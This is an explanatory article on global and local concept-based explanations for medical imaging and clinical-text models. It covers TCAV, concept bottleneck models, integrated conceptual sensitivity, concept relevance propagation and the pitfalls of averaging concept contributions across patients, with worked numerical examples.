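# Global and Local Explanations of Concept Contributions in Medical AI

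## What global and local concept explanations are

A concept explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties people can name, such as a polyp in the bowel or an irregular border on a mole. In medicine, researchers use these explanations to check whether a model that reads scans or photographs relies on findings a doctor would accept as evidence. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or class of patients, while a local explanation covers one prediction for one patient.

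When a model flags an endoscopy image as abnormal, the doctor may want to know why. A global explanation could be that polyps have a large effect on the model's "abnormal" label in general. A local explanation could be that a polyp in this image shifted the model's output towards "abnormal" by a certain amount. The global explanation can be right while the local one is wrong, because the image may show an inflamed bowel wall and no polyp.

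In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images labelled normal or abnormal. The abnormal label covered polyps, ulcerative colitis, haemorrhoids and two conditions of the oesophagus. The network correctly classified 95% of held-out images and 88% of images from other datasets. They then examined two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument", with one method that scores groups of images and another that scores single images.

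In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) describe a local explanation as answering "why is this patient diagnosed with this condition" and a global explanation as answering the same question for a set of patients. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) treat scope as a range from local to global and note that global techniques also work on a subgroup whose members share certain attributes. An explanation for a subgroup like this, for example patients with ulcerative colitis, is a cohort explanation.

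### Why concepts and not heatmaps

A neural network turns an image into a prediction through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers and computes a new list from it. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The last convolutional layer of the endoscopy model has 2,048 channels, each a small grid of activations, and none has a label that a doctor could read.

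The usual way to explain a prediction is a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that mattered most. Heatmaps remain the dominant form of explanation in gastrointestinal imaging, according to *A hybrid ViT-L/32–MaxViT-L architecture with adaptive gated fusion*, a July 2026 paper on classifying such images. They show which regions influenced the prediction, but not which features in those regions did. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a bird, a northern flicker, whose head is highlighted on the map. The viewer can't tell whether the prediction depended on the colour or the shape of the eye and the red stripe. This ambiguity is a practical problem in endoscopy. Storås and colleagues saw signs in preliminary experiments that their model responded to black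 image corners and bright reflections, so a red patch over a shiny polyp could mean that a model responded to the polyp or to the reflection.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from heatmaps. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, and established roughly whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The workers saw only two kinds of heatmap, on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to endoscopists. But the study shows that an intuitive-looking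 heatmap can give people very little information about what the model used.

A heatmap also explains only a single image. As Schrouff and colleagues point out, averaging pixel scores over many images doesn't reveal what matters for a class. A polyp, for example, appears in a different place in each patient.

A concept avoids both difficulties because it is a property that people can name and recognise in a case, and it keeps its meaning from one patient to the next. Researchers specify a concept by labelling images or collecting examples. For "polyp" and "instrument", Storås and colleagues assembled 20 pairs of example sets per concept, with 45 manually inspected images in each set. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from March 2026, suggests that such labour may be one reason why concept explanations have had little use in medical imaging so far.

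### The concept activation vector and the TCAV score

The best-known method for explaining an existing network through concepts is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. It does not require retraining the network.

The analyst first collects images that show a concept, such as polyps, and a set of random images. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer $l$. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points toward the concept's side. Moving an image's activations along the CAV makes them more like those of polyp images.

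Next comes a measurement on one case. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$, here "abnormal". The conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon\, v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

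A positive value means that a little more "polyp" in the activations would raise the score for "abnormal" in this image. The last step takes all the images that carry the class label, $N_k$ in number, and counts those with a sensitivity above zero, $N_k^{+}$. The TCAV score is the share that these make up:

$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{N_k^{+}}{N_k}$$

TCAV computes a sensitivity for every image but reports only the share that are positive. Suppose five abnormal images have polyp sensitivities of 2.0, 0.4, 0.03, 0.01 and −1.5. The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. This score does not reflect the size of any sensitivity, including the strongly negative one. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that one could use a metric that accounts for magnitude. Schrouff and colleagues explain that raw sensitivities have no known scale, and counting signs avoids having to compare them.

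A classifier will produce some direction even from two random sets of images, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The medical example concerned diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the concepts that doctors use scored high. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The consulting doctor said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance at grade 1. The scores are useful for repairing the model, but they don't identify the patients whose predicted grade the aneurysms had raised.

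Kim and colleagues designed their method to explain a whole class. They argued that local explanations may contradict each other for two members of the same class and so reduce trust. But the two explanations should differ if the model relied on a polyp in one patient and inflammation in the next.

The 2018 paper introduced the method, and researchers have since found much to correct. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that analysts can draw wrong conclusions if they build a CAV at only one layer, overlook entanglement between related concepts, or ignore that a CAV may depend on where the concept appears in the image. Its cautionary example is a skin-cancer study that used a single layer and opposing concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists newer ways to compute the vector, including subtracting the average activations of the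 comparison images from those of the concept images. It also replaces the hard count of signs, which is unstable for concepts with sensitivities near zero, with a graded one.

### Concept bottleneck models: weight, value and contribution

TCAV looks for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to represent them, but a model can also be trained to predict the concepts directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the model into two parts, $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts a value for each named concept from the image and $f$ makes the final prediction from those values alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the final prediction was the severity of osteoarthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can correct that value and get the model's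 new grade for that patient.

The arithmetic is simplest when $f$ is linear. The score for class $k$ is then

$$s_k(x)=b_k+\sum_j w_{jk}\,c_j(x)$$

Here $c_j(x)$ is the value of concept $j$ in case $x$, $w_{jk}$ is its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The value depends on the case, but the weight is the same for every patient. Their product, $w_{jk}c_j(x)$, is the concept's contribution to this patient's score. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) therefore take the weight as a concept's global importance and the product as its local importance. They warn against reading the value alone as importance, since a strongly present concept with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the score.

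Weight and contribution can diverge widely, as in this made-up example. Suppose the constant is zero, any score above zero means "abnormal", and a concept value of zero represents an average image.

| Concept | Weight | Value, patient A | Contribution, patient A | Value, patient B | Contribution, patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 2.0 | 1.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Inflammation | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
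| Total score | | | +2.6 | | +1.0 |

The model flags both patients. The polyp concept has the largest weight, and it correctly explains the flag for patient A. Patient B was flagged because of inflammation, even though the polyp concept counted against the flag. A doctor who had only the weights would look for a polyp in patient B.

The table measures values from an average image, and this choice of baseline affects the contributions. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) rescales every concept to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, so a contribution reflects how far a case departs from the average. This means an absent concept can also contribute. The paper's bird model recognised a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", but the lack of "a rosy breast" also raised the score.

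Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) handle absent concepts differently in *DDxBasis*. Their models for skin lesions, blood cells and chest X-rays give each learned concept a presence between 0 and 1 and allow no negative weights. An absent concept therefore contributes almost nothing, and evidence against a diagnosis appears only as evidence for a competing one. The contributions and the class constant still add up exactly to the class score. Because a clinician can't weigh up an exact list of 144 overlapping concepts, *DDxBasis* regroups them into a few contrasts between diagnoses.

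Some bottleneck models can't be read this way. Koh and colleagues used a linear final part to identify birds but a small nonlinear network for the knee X-rays. In that network, the effect of a bone spur can depend on the other findings, so there is no single weight to multiply.

### Encoded, used in general, used for this patient

A model may encode a concept without using it. If a linear classifier can tell polyp images from other images by their activations at a given layer, the information is present there, and Schnoor and colleagues take this classifier's accuracy as the test of encoding. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where the bars were red or green at random. Colour was irrelevant to the task, but the network still encoded it clearly enough to yield a valid CAV. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers,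 so a score meant to measure use can be significant for a concept that the model only encodes.

Evidence that a model uses a concept in general comes from its weights, or from a TCAV score if the score is reliable. For example, in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict 221 diagnoses from CT scans and ranked phrases from radiology reports by their importance to each classifier. One phrase about calcified aortic and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Age is a plausible link, since calcified arteries are common in older people. This global finding is worrying for anyone who planned to rely on those classifiers. The ranking does not establish whether calcification decided the prediction for a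 particular patient with a urinary tract infection, because that depends on the patient's own arteries.

TCAV computes a conceptual sensitivity for each image, but this behaves more like a weight than a contribution to the individual patient's prediction. It measures how the model's output would change if the image had slightly more of the concept, and it isn't multiplied by how much of the concept the image already has. In the linear case, the gradient is identical for every image, so the sensitivity is too, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The endoscopy model comes very close to this case. Storås and colleagues placed their CAVs at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet152, which is followed only by an averaging step and a linear layer. They report a polyp score of exactly 1 for abnormal images and exactly 0 for normal ones, and attribute this to polyps being present in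 all the abnormal test images and in none of the normal ones. But the architecture alone would force each score to 0 or 1, whatever the images contained.

In nonlinear networks, sensitivity to a concept varies between patients, but its size can still be misleading. Schrouff and colleagues note that a high value may accompany a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity and Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation are intended to measure how much a concept contributes to the prediction in a single case.

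Some local explanations name a concept without measuring how much it contributed to the prediction. Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023), in *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, describe a method for capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. For each image that the classifier predicts to be abnormal, their module retrieves the closest concept from a short list that includes mild and severe inflammation, ulcer and polyp. This gives the doctor a name for what is in the image, but a classifier can register that an image resembles a concept without the resemblance having much effect on its output.

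A concept's contribution is only as reliable as the concept value used to compute it, even when the contributions sum exactly to the model's score. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a bottleneck model that correctly detected a lamp's shade and a cat's leg, but the evidence for the shade peaked on the lamp's stem and the evidence for the leg peaked on the background. In an endoscopy model with the same flaw, the products of weight and value would still sum to the score, but the contribution labeled "polyp" might come from the instrument next to the polyp.

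## How a concept's contribution to one prediction is calculated

A polyp's contribution to one patient's prediction depends on how much more of the polyp concept the patient's image contains than the baseline, and on how strongly the model's output responds to that concept. The response is harder to calculate because in most networks it changes with everything else in the image.

### Why a slope is not a contribution

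TCAV's conceptual sensitivity measures only how strongly the prediction responds to a concept, and only at the patient's own position. Predicted probabilities saturate, flattening out as they near 0 or 1, so the same sensitivity can follow a small or a large rise in probability.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be when sensitivity is used to measure contribution. Many classifiers turn a raw score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function, $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, whose slope is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.09 at probabilities of both 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose two patients have these probabilities, and a polyp added 2 points to each patient's raw score. Their predictions are equally sensitive to "polyp", but without the polyp, the first patient's probability would have been 0.55 and the second's 0.015. The polyp therefore contributed 0.35 to the first prediction and 0.085 to the second.

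Multiplying the slope by the amount of polyp gives 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 for both patients, which is about half the true change in probability for the first and twice the true change for the second. On the raw score, the contribution is exactly 2 for both. Because researchers use both probability and the raw score, a contribution needs a stated scale as well as a baseline.

### A worked example with three concepts

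In a linear concept bottleneck, saturation is no problem as long as the analyst stays on the raw score. The weight is the slope, and it never changes. The contribution of concept $j$ is its weight times the distance between the patient's value and the baseline value $c_j'$:

$$\text{contribution}_j=w_j\,\big(c_j(x)-c_j'\big)$$

Suppose a bottleneck model for endoscopy images uses a constant of −1.5 and three concepts (polyp, inflammation and bleeding), each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present). The table shows how much each concept contributes to one patient's prediction, measured against two baselines. The first is an image with none of the concepts. The second is the average patient at a clinic for inflammatory bowel disease, with values of 0.2 for polyp, 0.7 for inflammation and 0.1 for bleeding.

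| Concept | Weight | Patient's value | Contribution against a concept-free image | Contribution against the clinic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp | 3.0 | 0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Inflammation | 2.0 | 0.8 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Bleeding | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | +3.4 | +1.3 |

Polyp has the largest weight but is never the largest contributor. Inflammation contributes most when the patient's image is compared with the concept-free image. When it is compared with the clinic average, bleeding contributes most and inflammation contributes least, because most patients at that clinic have inflammation.

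Both columns are correct, because the contributions in each add up to the difference between the patient's raw score and the baseline's. The patient scores 1.9, the concept-free image −1.5 and the average clinic patient 0.6. The choice of baseline can also change a contribution's sign. If the baseline were a group whose average polyp value is 0.6, this patient's polyp contribution would be −0.9. A doctor who wants to know why the model flagged the image at all needs something like the concept-free baseline, while the clinic average suits a doctor who wants to know why this patient scored higher than the others.

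Concept contributions add up exactly only in the raw score. This patient's predicted probability is 0.87. Removing inflammation alone would lower it by 0.30, and removing either polyp or bleeding alone would lower it by 0.14. Those three drops total about 0.58, but removing all three concepts at once would lower the probability by 0.69.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

In most medical image networks, which are not linear bottlenecks, the slope along a CAV changes from point to point. Schrouff and colleagues' integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) therefore averages the slope over the whole route from the baseline to the patient. It adapts integrated gradients, an established technique for scoring pixels.

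The analyst first runs the patient's image through the network and records its activations $a$ at the layer where the CAV lies, then does the same for a baseline image to get $a'$. A straight line connects these two sets of activations. The analyst computes the slope of the class probability along the CAV at many points on the line, 50 for example, and takes the average. The last step multiplies this average by the distance between patient and baseline in the direction of the concept:

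$$\text{ICS}=\big[(a-a')\cdot v_C\big]\times\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\;d\alpha$$

This is the same product as in the linear bottleneck, but with an average slope in place of the weight. For the two patients with polyps, the slope between "no polyp" and the patient's value averages about 0.175 and 0.043. Multiplying these by 2 gives the correct contributions of 0.35 and 0.085. An ICS of 0.35 means that movement along the concept's direction accounts for a change of 0.35 in predicted probability from the baseline.

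*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) provides some independent support for averaging along a path. It compared several ways of scoring how concepts at one layer of a vision model influence concepts at the next, by deleting or inserting concept vectors at the earlier layer and tracking the later concept's activation. With integrated gradients, activation fell faster on deletion and rose faster on insertion than with the other methods. Inserting only the positively scored vectors sometimes activated the later concept more strongly than inserting all of them, which suggests that the negatively scored vectors had been suppressing it.

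*Visual-TCAV* (2024) pairs a numerical concept attribution for each image with a map of where the concept appears in the network's activations, because the number alone doesn't show where in the image the concept is.

### What the baseline does to the score

Users of integrated gradients usually pick a baseline meant to carry no information, such as a black or white image. Schrouff and colleagues tested such inputs on their network, which distinguishes vertical bars from horizontal ones. The network gave a 62% probability of "vertical" for a black image and 100% for a white image. It made very confident predictions for random noise, some "vertical" and others "horizontal". The average of the activations over the dataset gave a probability between 1% and 6%, depending on the layer.

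With a white baseline, there is almost no change in the prediction to explain for an image of a vertical bar, because the model predicts "vertical" for both the baseline and the image. A black baseline could cause a similar problem for an endoscopy model that responds to black image corners.

One remedy is to construct activations for which the model's predicted probability is exactly 0.5. At the last layer of a two-class model, this baseline reduces ICS to a short formula:

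$$\text{ICS}=\cos^2(v_C,w)\,\big(p-0.5\big)$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of the last layer and $p$ is the patient's predicted probability. The formula depends on $p$, which Schrouff and colleagues regard as an improvement over raw sensitivity, but it has no term for how much of the concept the patient has. Two patients with a probability of 0.9 would get the same polyp score even if one had a polyp and the other had only an inflamed bowel wall. Every concept would also get the same sign, so none could count against the flag. At this layer and with this baseline, the local explanation gives no information about the patient beyond the probability.

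The concept-forgetting baseline is better suited to explaining a single patient. It keeps the patient's own activations and subtracts an amount $\lambda$ of the concept, so that $a'=a-\lambda v_C$. The line from baseline to patient then runs exactly along the CAV, no other direction contributes, and the integral turns into a subtraction:

$$\text{ICS}=h_k(a)-h_k(a-\lambda v_C)$$

The result is the patient's predicted probability minus the predicted probability with less of the concept. It depends heavily on $\lambda$. Every concept scores close to zero if $\lambda$ is small, while a large $\lambda$ can make the subtraction push the activations so far that every direction seems to matter. Schrouff and colleagues left the tuning of $\lambda$ to future work.

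One natural setting, called the concept-occluding baseline, subtracts just enough to reach the boundary of the concept classifier. This boundary separates "polyp" from "no polyp", so the comparison is with an ambiguous case rather than a patient who clearly has no polyp.

Both baselines remove the concept from the model's activations rather than from the patient, and the altered activations may not correspond to any real image. Schrouff and colleagues produced an image that looked identical to the original but whose activations lay on the opposite side of the concept boundary, and the model's prediction did not change. They therefore caution against interpreting ICS as the concept's causal effect.

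ICS scores also do not necessarily add up to the prediction. They would if the concept vectors were perpendicular and together spanned the whole layer, but a handful of clinical concepts covers only a small part of a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the concepts overlap. If separate CAVs for "polyp" and "raised growth" pointed in the same direction, each would receive the full score, so reading the scores as percentage shares would count the same evidence twice.

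ICS also assumes that a concept has a single direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) show that this assumption can fail, using a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network may separate the four animals perfectly and still place tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square in its activation space, with lions and cows at the other two. No flat boundary then separates striped animals from plain ones, so a CAV for "striped" has no clear meaning. Their alternative defines a concept by a region that can have several parts, and checks whether a case falls inside it. This method can handle concepts scattered across the activation space, but it detects only whether a concept is present, not how far it moved the output.

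### Concept relevance propagation

The method of Achtibat and colleagues, concept relevance propagation, requires neither labelled examples of a concept nor a baseline image. It starts from the model's score for the predicted class and works backwards. Each unit in the network passes its share of the score, called its relevance, down to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each put in. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $w_{ij}$, it receives

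$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\;R_j$$

Under this basic rule, no relevance is lost between layers, and the relevance of all the pixels still adds up to the class score.

To isolate one concept, the analyst pauses the backward pass at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except that concept's to zero, and then continues the pass down to the pixels. This produces a heatmap for that channel alone, and the heatmap's sum is the concept's score for the image. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a dog, "fur" scored higher than "eye". An ordinary heatmap did not show this because it combines all the concepts.

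The analyst can also add up relevance within part of the image. In endoscopy, this would show how much of the "polyp" score comes from the polyp and how much from an instrument next to it. Storås and colleagues used concept relevance propagation to explain single images in their endoscopy study.

A concept's relevance score can differ from how much the output would change if the concept were absent. Suppose a unit receives +3 from a polyp channel, +3 from a redness channel and −5 from another channel, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 1, and the rule assigns relevances of 3, 3 and −5, which add up to that output. But without the polyp channel, the output would fall to 0, a drop of 1, not 3. The rule also uses zero activation as its reference point, so a channel with zero activation always receives zero relevance, and the absence of a finding can't count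 as evidence unless some other channel responds to that absence.

The analyst still has to find out what a channel represents. Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the channel was most relevant to the prediction, rather than those that activate it most strongly, because a channel may activate strongly without contributing to the prediction. A person then looks at the images and names the channel, which is subjective.

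For simplicity, the method treats each channel as exactly one concept. The paper's analysis of the northern flicker shows that this is only an approximation, because two channels both represented "dots". An analyst can handle such a case by letting several channels through together. A channel that responds to both polyps and bright reflections is harder to handle, because it has a single relevance score that no choice of channels can split.

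### Models whose contributions add up exactly

Some models compute a prediction by adding up concept contributions, so no separate method has to reconstruct them afterwards. The linear bottleneck is the simplest design of this type. Its named concepts may not carry all the information needed for accurate predictions, so some designs also include an unnamed part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model built around a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its output scores split exactly into contributions, including a component for whatever the named concepts miss.

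Such a split can be exact and still leave most of the score unexplained. Huang and colleagues examined an earlier bottleneck design that had an unexplained branch alongside its concepts. This branch accounted for 35% to 79% of the margin by which the model's chosen answer scored higher than the alternatives.

The fixed weights of a linear bottleneck are also restrictive in medicine, where the importance of one finding often depends on the others. Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the weights vary with the case:

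$$f(x)=\sum_k \theta_k(x)\,h_k(x)$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the value of concept $k$, and $\theta_k(x)$ is a weight that the network computes for this case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) calls such weights local coefficients, in contrast to global coefficients, which all cases share. Inflammation can therefore contribute differently to the predictions for two patients in whom it is equally severe, and no single table of weights describes the model.

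Because the weights can change from case to case, any model can fit the formula by using one concept whose value is always 1 and making its weight the model's entire output. The concept's contribution is then exact but doesn't explain how the model reached its prediction. Designers therefore train the weights to stay similar for similar cases, and they restrict the concepts. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) lists the criteria for good concepts: they should retain the relevant information, be few and non-overlapping, and make immediate sense to a person.

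*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie, 2026) presents a model that detects Parkinson's disease using data from pressure sensors in the shoes of 306 people. The model learns 16 gait concepts, such as disrupted loading of the midfoot. The paper describes each prediction as the sum of the concept values, each multiplied by a weight that varies by case. In the specified architecture, however, this sum passes through two more layers before it becomes a probability, so the contributions add up to an intermediate number rather than the output. The design does not require the probability to rise when this number rises, so a positive contribution could in principle lower the predicted probability of disease.

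Two other details make these explanations less personal than they appear from the formula. Training penalises differences in the weights across a batch of cases, which pushes the model towards the same weights for everyone. Each explanation also covers a single 1.28-second window of walking, whereas a person's result is the average over many windows.

*DDxBasis*, the November 2026 model from Huang and colleagues, keeps its weights fixed and lets only the presence of each concept vary with the patient. Its new element is the baseline, which is a competing diagnosis. If concept $u$ has presence $g_u(x)$ and weight $W_{uk}$ for diagnosis $k$, its contribution to the choice of diagnosis $\hat k$ over the alternative $\tilde k$ is

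$$g_u(x)\,\big(W_{u\hat k}-W_{u\tilde k}\big)$$

If the concept "irregular pigment" has a presence of 0.9 in a skin lesion, and its weights are 2.0 for melanoma, 1.5 for an ordinary mole and 0.1 for a benign keratosis, it adds 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to the melanoma score, 1.35 to the mole score and 0.09 to the keratosis score. It therefore favours melanoma over keratosis by 1.71, but over a mole by only 0.45. For a doctor deciding between melanoma and a mole, this concept does little to distinguish them.

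The model has four to six axes, which are broader contrasts between diagnoses. Each concept's evidence is divided among the axes in proportions that sum to one, so no evidence is lost when it is regrouped by axis. One to three axes typically account for 80% of the evidence in favour of a prediction, while it takes 15 to 27 individual concepts to account for the same share.

Huang and colleagues caution that an axis may not correspond to a single clinical variable, even though its contribution is exact. On chest X-rays, one axis followed the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient. Hospitals often use a different direction for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the axis could predict disease without reflecting anything in the lungs. Among images taken in the standard direction, the best name for the same axis was hyperinflation, or over-expanded lungs. A doctor couldn't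 tell from the contribution alone whether the patient's lungs or the position of the X-ray machine had produced it.

### Attribution in clinical notes

Contributions can also explain models that process text. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) work with models that use discharge notes from intensive care to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Their concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The main version has 8,192 features and uses at most 64 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each feature has its own direction in the activations, much like a CAV. A language model names each feature based on the ten passages that activate it most strongly.

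The contribution of feature $j$ to the prediction for note $x$ is

$$A_j(x)=\sum_t z_{t,j}(x)\;\nabla_t s(x)\cdot d_j$$

where $z_{t,j}(x)$ is the strength of the feature at token $t$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $s(x)$ is the raw score for death. The formula multiplies the amount of the feature by the slope at each token and adds up the results over the note. A positive total means that the feature pushed the prediction towards death.

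The baseline is the same note with only feature $j$ subtracted from the activations. To get the exact effects, an analyst would have to subtract each feature in the dictionary separately and rerun the rest of the model each time. The formula estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass. It assumes that the slope at the original note stays constant between the note and the baseline, so the estimates would be exact if the rest of the model were linear.

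For the two patients with polyps, the same assumption gave 0.18 for both, but the true contributions were 0.35 and 0.085. Mu and Chen avoid that error by using the raw score, which doesn't flatten out when the model is confident. The layers in between are still nonlinear, so Mu and Chen tested how much error remained. In each of 30 held-out notes, they removed about 180 features one at a time, choosing the most active and those with the largest estimated contributions. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects averaged 0.976 per note, so the formula put the features in almost exactly the right order. Its estimates of the effects' sizes were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38.

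A doctor can therefore trust the list of the most influential features more than the numbers next to them. The test also excluded notes with a predicted probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, so it did not cover the model's most confident predictions.

The contributions do not add up to the raw score. The autoencoder does not capture all of the activations, and the part it misses still affects the prediction but is not assigned a contribution. Features can also be redundant. If two features both represent metastatic cancer, removing either one may have little effect on the prediction because the other remains.

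The removal test also doesn't establish that a feature has the right name. Mu and Chen list "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, among the features that raised predicted risk most, but their appendix describes this feature as worsening or new symptoms in general. The sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like advice on when to call the doctor after an operation. For a surgical patient with healthy lungs, the calculation could correctly measure how much this feature raised the score while the explanation named a disease the patient doesn't have.

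## What is lost when contributions are aggregated over patients

A model's predictions for a thousand patients give a thousand contributions for every concept, but its developers usually want one number per concept, so researchers calculate the contribution for each case and then aggregate. *ConceptM$^3$oE* (2026), which describes a model for pathology, averages each concept's contributions within a class. *Visual-TCAV* averages over many images of a class, for example 200. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for evaluating concept explanations, takes a concept's largest score in any case of the class, and TCAV counts positive signs. Depending on the aggregation method, the same concepts can be ranked in almost any order.

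### A hundred patients and three concepts

Suppose a model predicts a disease in 100 patients from three concepts. Each concept's contribution is measured in log-odds, the score that the logistic function turns into a probability. Contributions are relative to a baseline, which is a fixed reference patient. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.6, adding 2 by about 7, and adding 4 by about 55.

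Concept A contributes +0.5 in every patient. Concept B contributes +4 in five patients and 0 in the other 95. Concept C contributes +2 in fifty patients and −2 in the other fifty.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the signed contributions | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Mean absolute value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | C, A, B |
| Share of positive contributions | 100% | 5% | 50% | A, C, B |
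| Largest contribution | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | B, C, A |
| Share of patients in whom the concept has the largest effect | 0% | 5% | 95% | C, B, A |

Three concepts can stand in six possible orders, and these five summaries produce five of them. The arithmetic is correct in every row.

B has the lowest mean absolute value, yet it makes the largest contribution in its five patients. Suppose the reference patient has log-odds of −2 and C contributes −2 in one of the five. That patient's score is −2 + 0.5 + 4 − 2 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62. Without B, the score would be −3.5 and the probability 0.03. A doctor who relied on the ranking by mean absolute value would look first at C, which lowered this patient's score. A has the highest signed mean and the largest share of positive contributions, but it does not have the largest effect in any patient.

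Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) warn in *Summarize with Caution* that drawing conclusions about individuals from a single summary statistic can lead to ecological fallacies, which are inferences from a property of a group to a property of one of its members. For example, concluding that B added little for a particular patient because it adds only 0.2 on average is roughly right for 95 patients and badly wrong for five. Concluding that C had no effect on a particular patient because its average is zero is wrong for all 100. The mean absolute value gives the right size for C in every patient, but doesn't show whether C raised or lowered the score.

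Inferring the model's overall behavior from a single patient fails too. Someone who had seen only the local explanation for one of B's five patients might conclude that the model mainly detects B.

### How far the average is from one patient

The size of the error has an exact formula. Let $\phi_i$ be a concept's contribution in patient $i$, let $m$ be the mean over all $n$ patients, and suppose someone uses a single number $g$ as every patient's contribution. Each error splits into two parts, $\phi_i-g=(\phi_i-m)+(m-g)$. Squaring this and averaging over the patients gives

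$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-g)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\phi_i-m)^2+(m-g)^2$$

The cross-term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the contributions. The second is zero when $g$ is the mean, so the mean is the single number with the lowest mean squared error, and that error equals the variance.

For concept A, the variance is 0 because the average is exactly right for every patient. For B, the variance is 0.76. The average of 0.2 is off by 0.2 in 95 patients and by 3.8 in the other five, who account for 95% of the total squared error. For C, the variance is 4 because the average is off by 2 in every patient. Using C's mean absolute value of 2 as everyone's contribution doubles the mean squared error to 8, because 2 is right for half the patients and off by 4 for the rest.

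Collecting data from more patients doesn't help. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the developer would know B's average very precisely, but that average would be just as wrong about each patient.

Reporting the standard deviation next to the mean would at least show how much contributions vary between patients. It is 0 for A, about 0.9 for B and 2 for C, but it wouldn't identify B's five patients. According to *$\phi$-Table* (2025), the common format for global explanations is still a ranking by size, with no statistical summary of direction, uncertainty or stability.

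### When every signed average is zero

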